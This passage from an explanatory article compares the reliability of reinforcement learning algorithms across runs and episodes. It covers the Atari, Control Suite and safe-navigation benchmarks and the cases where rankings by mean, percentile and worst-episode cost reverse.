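The Atari comparison used existing training data for DQN and three of its descendants on 60 games. A simplified version of Rainbow had significantly better median performance than IQN (implicit quantile networks), which predicts a range of possible returns instead of only their average. IQN beat Rainbow on many of the reliability measures, although not all of these differences were statistically significant.

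The Atari data contain only five runs per game, so the risk across runs on any one game depends on one or two results. The interquartile range, by contrast, isn't affected by one complete failure, because with the usual method of calculating percentiles it is the distance between the second-best and second-worst of the five runs.

Averaging ranks over 60 games can reveal a general tendency, because an algorithm that failed in 10% of its runs on every game would have at least one failed run on about 25 of them. The average rank cannot show which algorithm is more reliable on a particular game, such as Breakout.

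Researchers have since used these measures on other problems. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses them to compare reward functions for agents that defend computer networks. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines them with measures specific to epidemic control and finds that the ranking by mean reward is not robust. Ranking by the epidemic measures alone closely matches the combined ranking, partly because the combined ranking includes those measures.

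### Two reversals with 100 runs per task

Tanaka and Mahmood trained each of four algorithms 100 times on each of 48 Control Suite tasks, which gave them enough runs to compare the worst ones directly. The algorithms were PPO, SAC, TD-MPC (which plans a few steps ahead with a learned model of the environment) and its successor, TD-MPC2. The table shows averages over the tasks, as percentages of the maximum return.

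| | Training steps | Mean, all training | 5th percentile, all training | Mean, last 100,000 steps | 5th percentile, last 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 28.1 | 20.6 | 29.9 | 21.1 |
| SAC | 1 million | 26.8 | 22.2 | 32.5 | 25.9 |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 39.2 | 33.7 | 48.1 | 41.6 |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 40.0 | 32.6 | 48.7 | 38.7 |

Over all of training, PPO leads SAC by 1.3 points on the mean but trails it at the 5th percentile. PPO's 5th-percentile run is 7.5 points below its mean, while SAC's is 4.6 points below.

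The unequal training lengths make this reversal hard to interpret. A run's score is its average over all of training, including the early period when the agent can do little. PPO had ten times as many steps to make up for a slow start. In the last 100,000 steps, SAC leads on both measures despite its shorter training.

The reversal between TD-MPC2 and TD-MPC is more convincing, because both trained for the same number of steps and it persists at the end of training. In the last 100,000 steps, TD-MPC2 is 0.6 points ahead on the mean but 2.9 points behind at the 5th percentile. Tanaka and Mahmood point to a task of balancing a pole on a cart, where TD-MPC2's 5th-percentile learning curve shows failures that its standard-error band hides.

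With 100 runs on each of 48 tasks, random variation between seeds should mostly average out, so these small gaps are probably real for this set of tasks. Different tasks could easily change them. The averages also don't show which algorithm has the better 5th percentile on a particular task.

### When the ranking stays the same

Neither reversal affects the larger gap in the table. TD-MPC and TD-MPC2 lead PPO and SAC by about 11 points or more on the mean, and by about as much at the 5th percentile. Over all of training, TD-MPC's 5th percentile is slightly higher than SAC's 95th percentile (32.6).

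The gap is wider still on Atari. Tanaka and Mahmood trained DQN and Rainbow 100 times each on five games, with sticky actions and random numbers of no-ops at the start. The scores are percentages of the range between the lowest and highest scores seen on each game, averaged over the five games and all of training:

| | 5th percentile | Mean | 95th percentile | Distance from 5th to 95th percentile |
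|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 11.1 | 22.5 | 28.4 | 17.4 |
| Rainbow | 48.8 | 56.5 | 63.2 | 14.3 |

Rainbow's 5th percentile is about 20 points above DQN's 95th. On a single game with such a gap, a random Rainbow run would outscore a random DQN run at least 90% of the time, since 0.95 × 0.95 is about 0.90. The gap is also wide in the last 500,000 steps, where Rainbow's 5th percentile is 60.7 and DQN's 95th is 31.8.

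Rainbow's runs vary about as much as DQN's, but around a far higher average, so Rainbow is the better choice whether one compares the mean, the median or the worst runs. This doesn't contradict Chan and colleagues' Atari results, in which Rainbow lost to IQN on measures relative to each algorithm's own performance.

### Reversals in the worst episodes

Rankings can also change when researchers compare episodes of trained policies. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* tests five algorithms designed to keep the average safety cost per episode below 25. In PointGoal1, a simulated robot has to reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards. The researchers trained each algorithm three times, except PPO-Lagrangian, which they trained four times.

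| Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | Mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |

CPO has by far the lowest mean cost and is the only algorithm within the limit, but it ranks fourth on the worst episodes. Three runs are too few to be sure that its worst episodes have a higher cost than TRPO-Lagrangian's. Still, CPO's large advantage in mean cost does not extend to its worst episodes. Its return is also so low that it hardly does the task.

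Other navigation tasks gave mixed results. On PointGoal2, PPO-Lagrangian had a higher mean cost than SAC-Lagrangian (90 versus 55) but a lower cost in its worst episodes (297 versus 475). On PointPush1, where the robot must push a box, SAC-Lagrangian did better than PPO-Lagrangian on both measures.

Ranking first on the worst episodes doesn't make a policy acceptable. None of the five algorithms on PointGoal1 came close to the cost limit of 25 in its worst episodes, and none of the 16 stricter configurations tried on this task met the limit either. As training penalised cost more heavily, the return fell towards zero, but cost in the worst episodes stayed high.

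### Why a narrow spread can mean that every run failed

An algorithm that scored close to zero in every run would beat all four algorithms in Tanaka and Mahmood's Control Suite comparison if the ranking used only spread.

Tanaka and Mahmood based their main comparison of spread on the 21 tasks where every algorithm's 95th-percentile run scored at least 200, so that such failures would not look like consistency. The average distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles over all of training was 12.0% for TD-MPC, 18.2% for TD-MPC2, 19.9% for SAC and 29.3% for PPO.

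This makes the comparison fairer but hides tasks on which nearly all of an algorithm's runs fail. TD-MPC has the narrowest spread, yet even its 95th-percentile run scored below 200 on 17 of the 48 tasks. The selection also depends on which algorithms are in the study, because adding a weak one can remove tasks that the others learned well. Tanaka and Mahmood therefore repeated the calculation, leaving out only the tasks that each algorithm had failed. The ranking stayed the same, although each algorithm's average then covered a different set of tasks.

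The 5th percentile avoids this problem, because an algorithm that always fails gets a low score. Safety costs need a similar check against the return, because a robot that barely moves can't speed. On a version of Ant that penalises speeding, PPO-Lagrangian's worst episodes had an average safety cost of 15, which is within the limit, but its return was only 171. SAC-Lagrangian had a return of 2,909 on the same task, and the safety cost of its worst episodes was only 6.1.

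### When a reversal should change the choice

The choice between TD-MPC and TD-MPC2 depends on how many times the developer can train. TD-MPC2 is better for a developer who can train many policies and keep the best, because it leads slightly at the 95th percentile (44.8 compared with 43.2 over all of training). A developer who can train only once might prefer TD-MPC, which has a slightly lower mean but does better when a run goes badly.

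*Beyond Expected Return* (2023) proposes a way to make this trade-off explicit for the returns of a single policy. It recommends ranking policies by a lower confidence bound, which in its usual form is

score = mean − α × spread,

where α sets how much the user dislikes variation. With α = 0, the score is just the mean. Suppose one policy averages 900 with a spread of 200 and another averages 850 with a spread of 50. The first ranks higher if α is below one third and the second if it is above. The paper reports a trade-off between performance and consistency among popular algorithms, so users will often face such a choice.

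This score can penalise a policy for occasionally doing very well, because unusually good episodes increase the spread as well as bad ones. Users worried about catastrophic failures would do better to compare the absolute scores of the worst episodes. A policy that loses half its usual score in a bad episode may still be preferable to a consistently mediocre one, unless the bad episode involves a fall that could injure someone.

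The measure also has to match how the system will be used. SAC's advantage over TD3 during training matters for a robot that learns on the job, but it is little help in judging a finished policy, whose risk depends on its own worst episodes. Rahn and colleagues found that policies from the same algorithm could have similar average returns but very different risks of failure after one more update. A developer with several good policies therefore needs to test each one instead of relying on the algorithm's rank.

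Rankings can also change with the task. On most of Chan and colleagues' MuJoCo tasks, SAC's scores varied less across runs than the other algorithms' scores, but on HalfCheetah they varied slightly more. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, one algorithm's return on PointGoal1 stayed near 27 with one, four and eight hazards, while the cost of its worst episodes rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. That experiment used a single seed, and the result with two hazards did not fit the trend. But a developer who tested the algorithm with one hazard and looked only at the return would have had no warning of the higher costs with eight.
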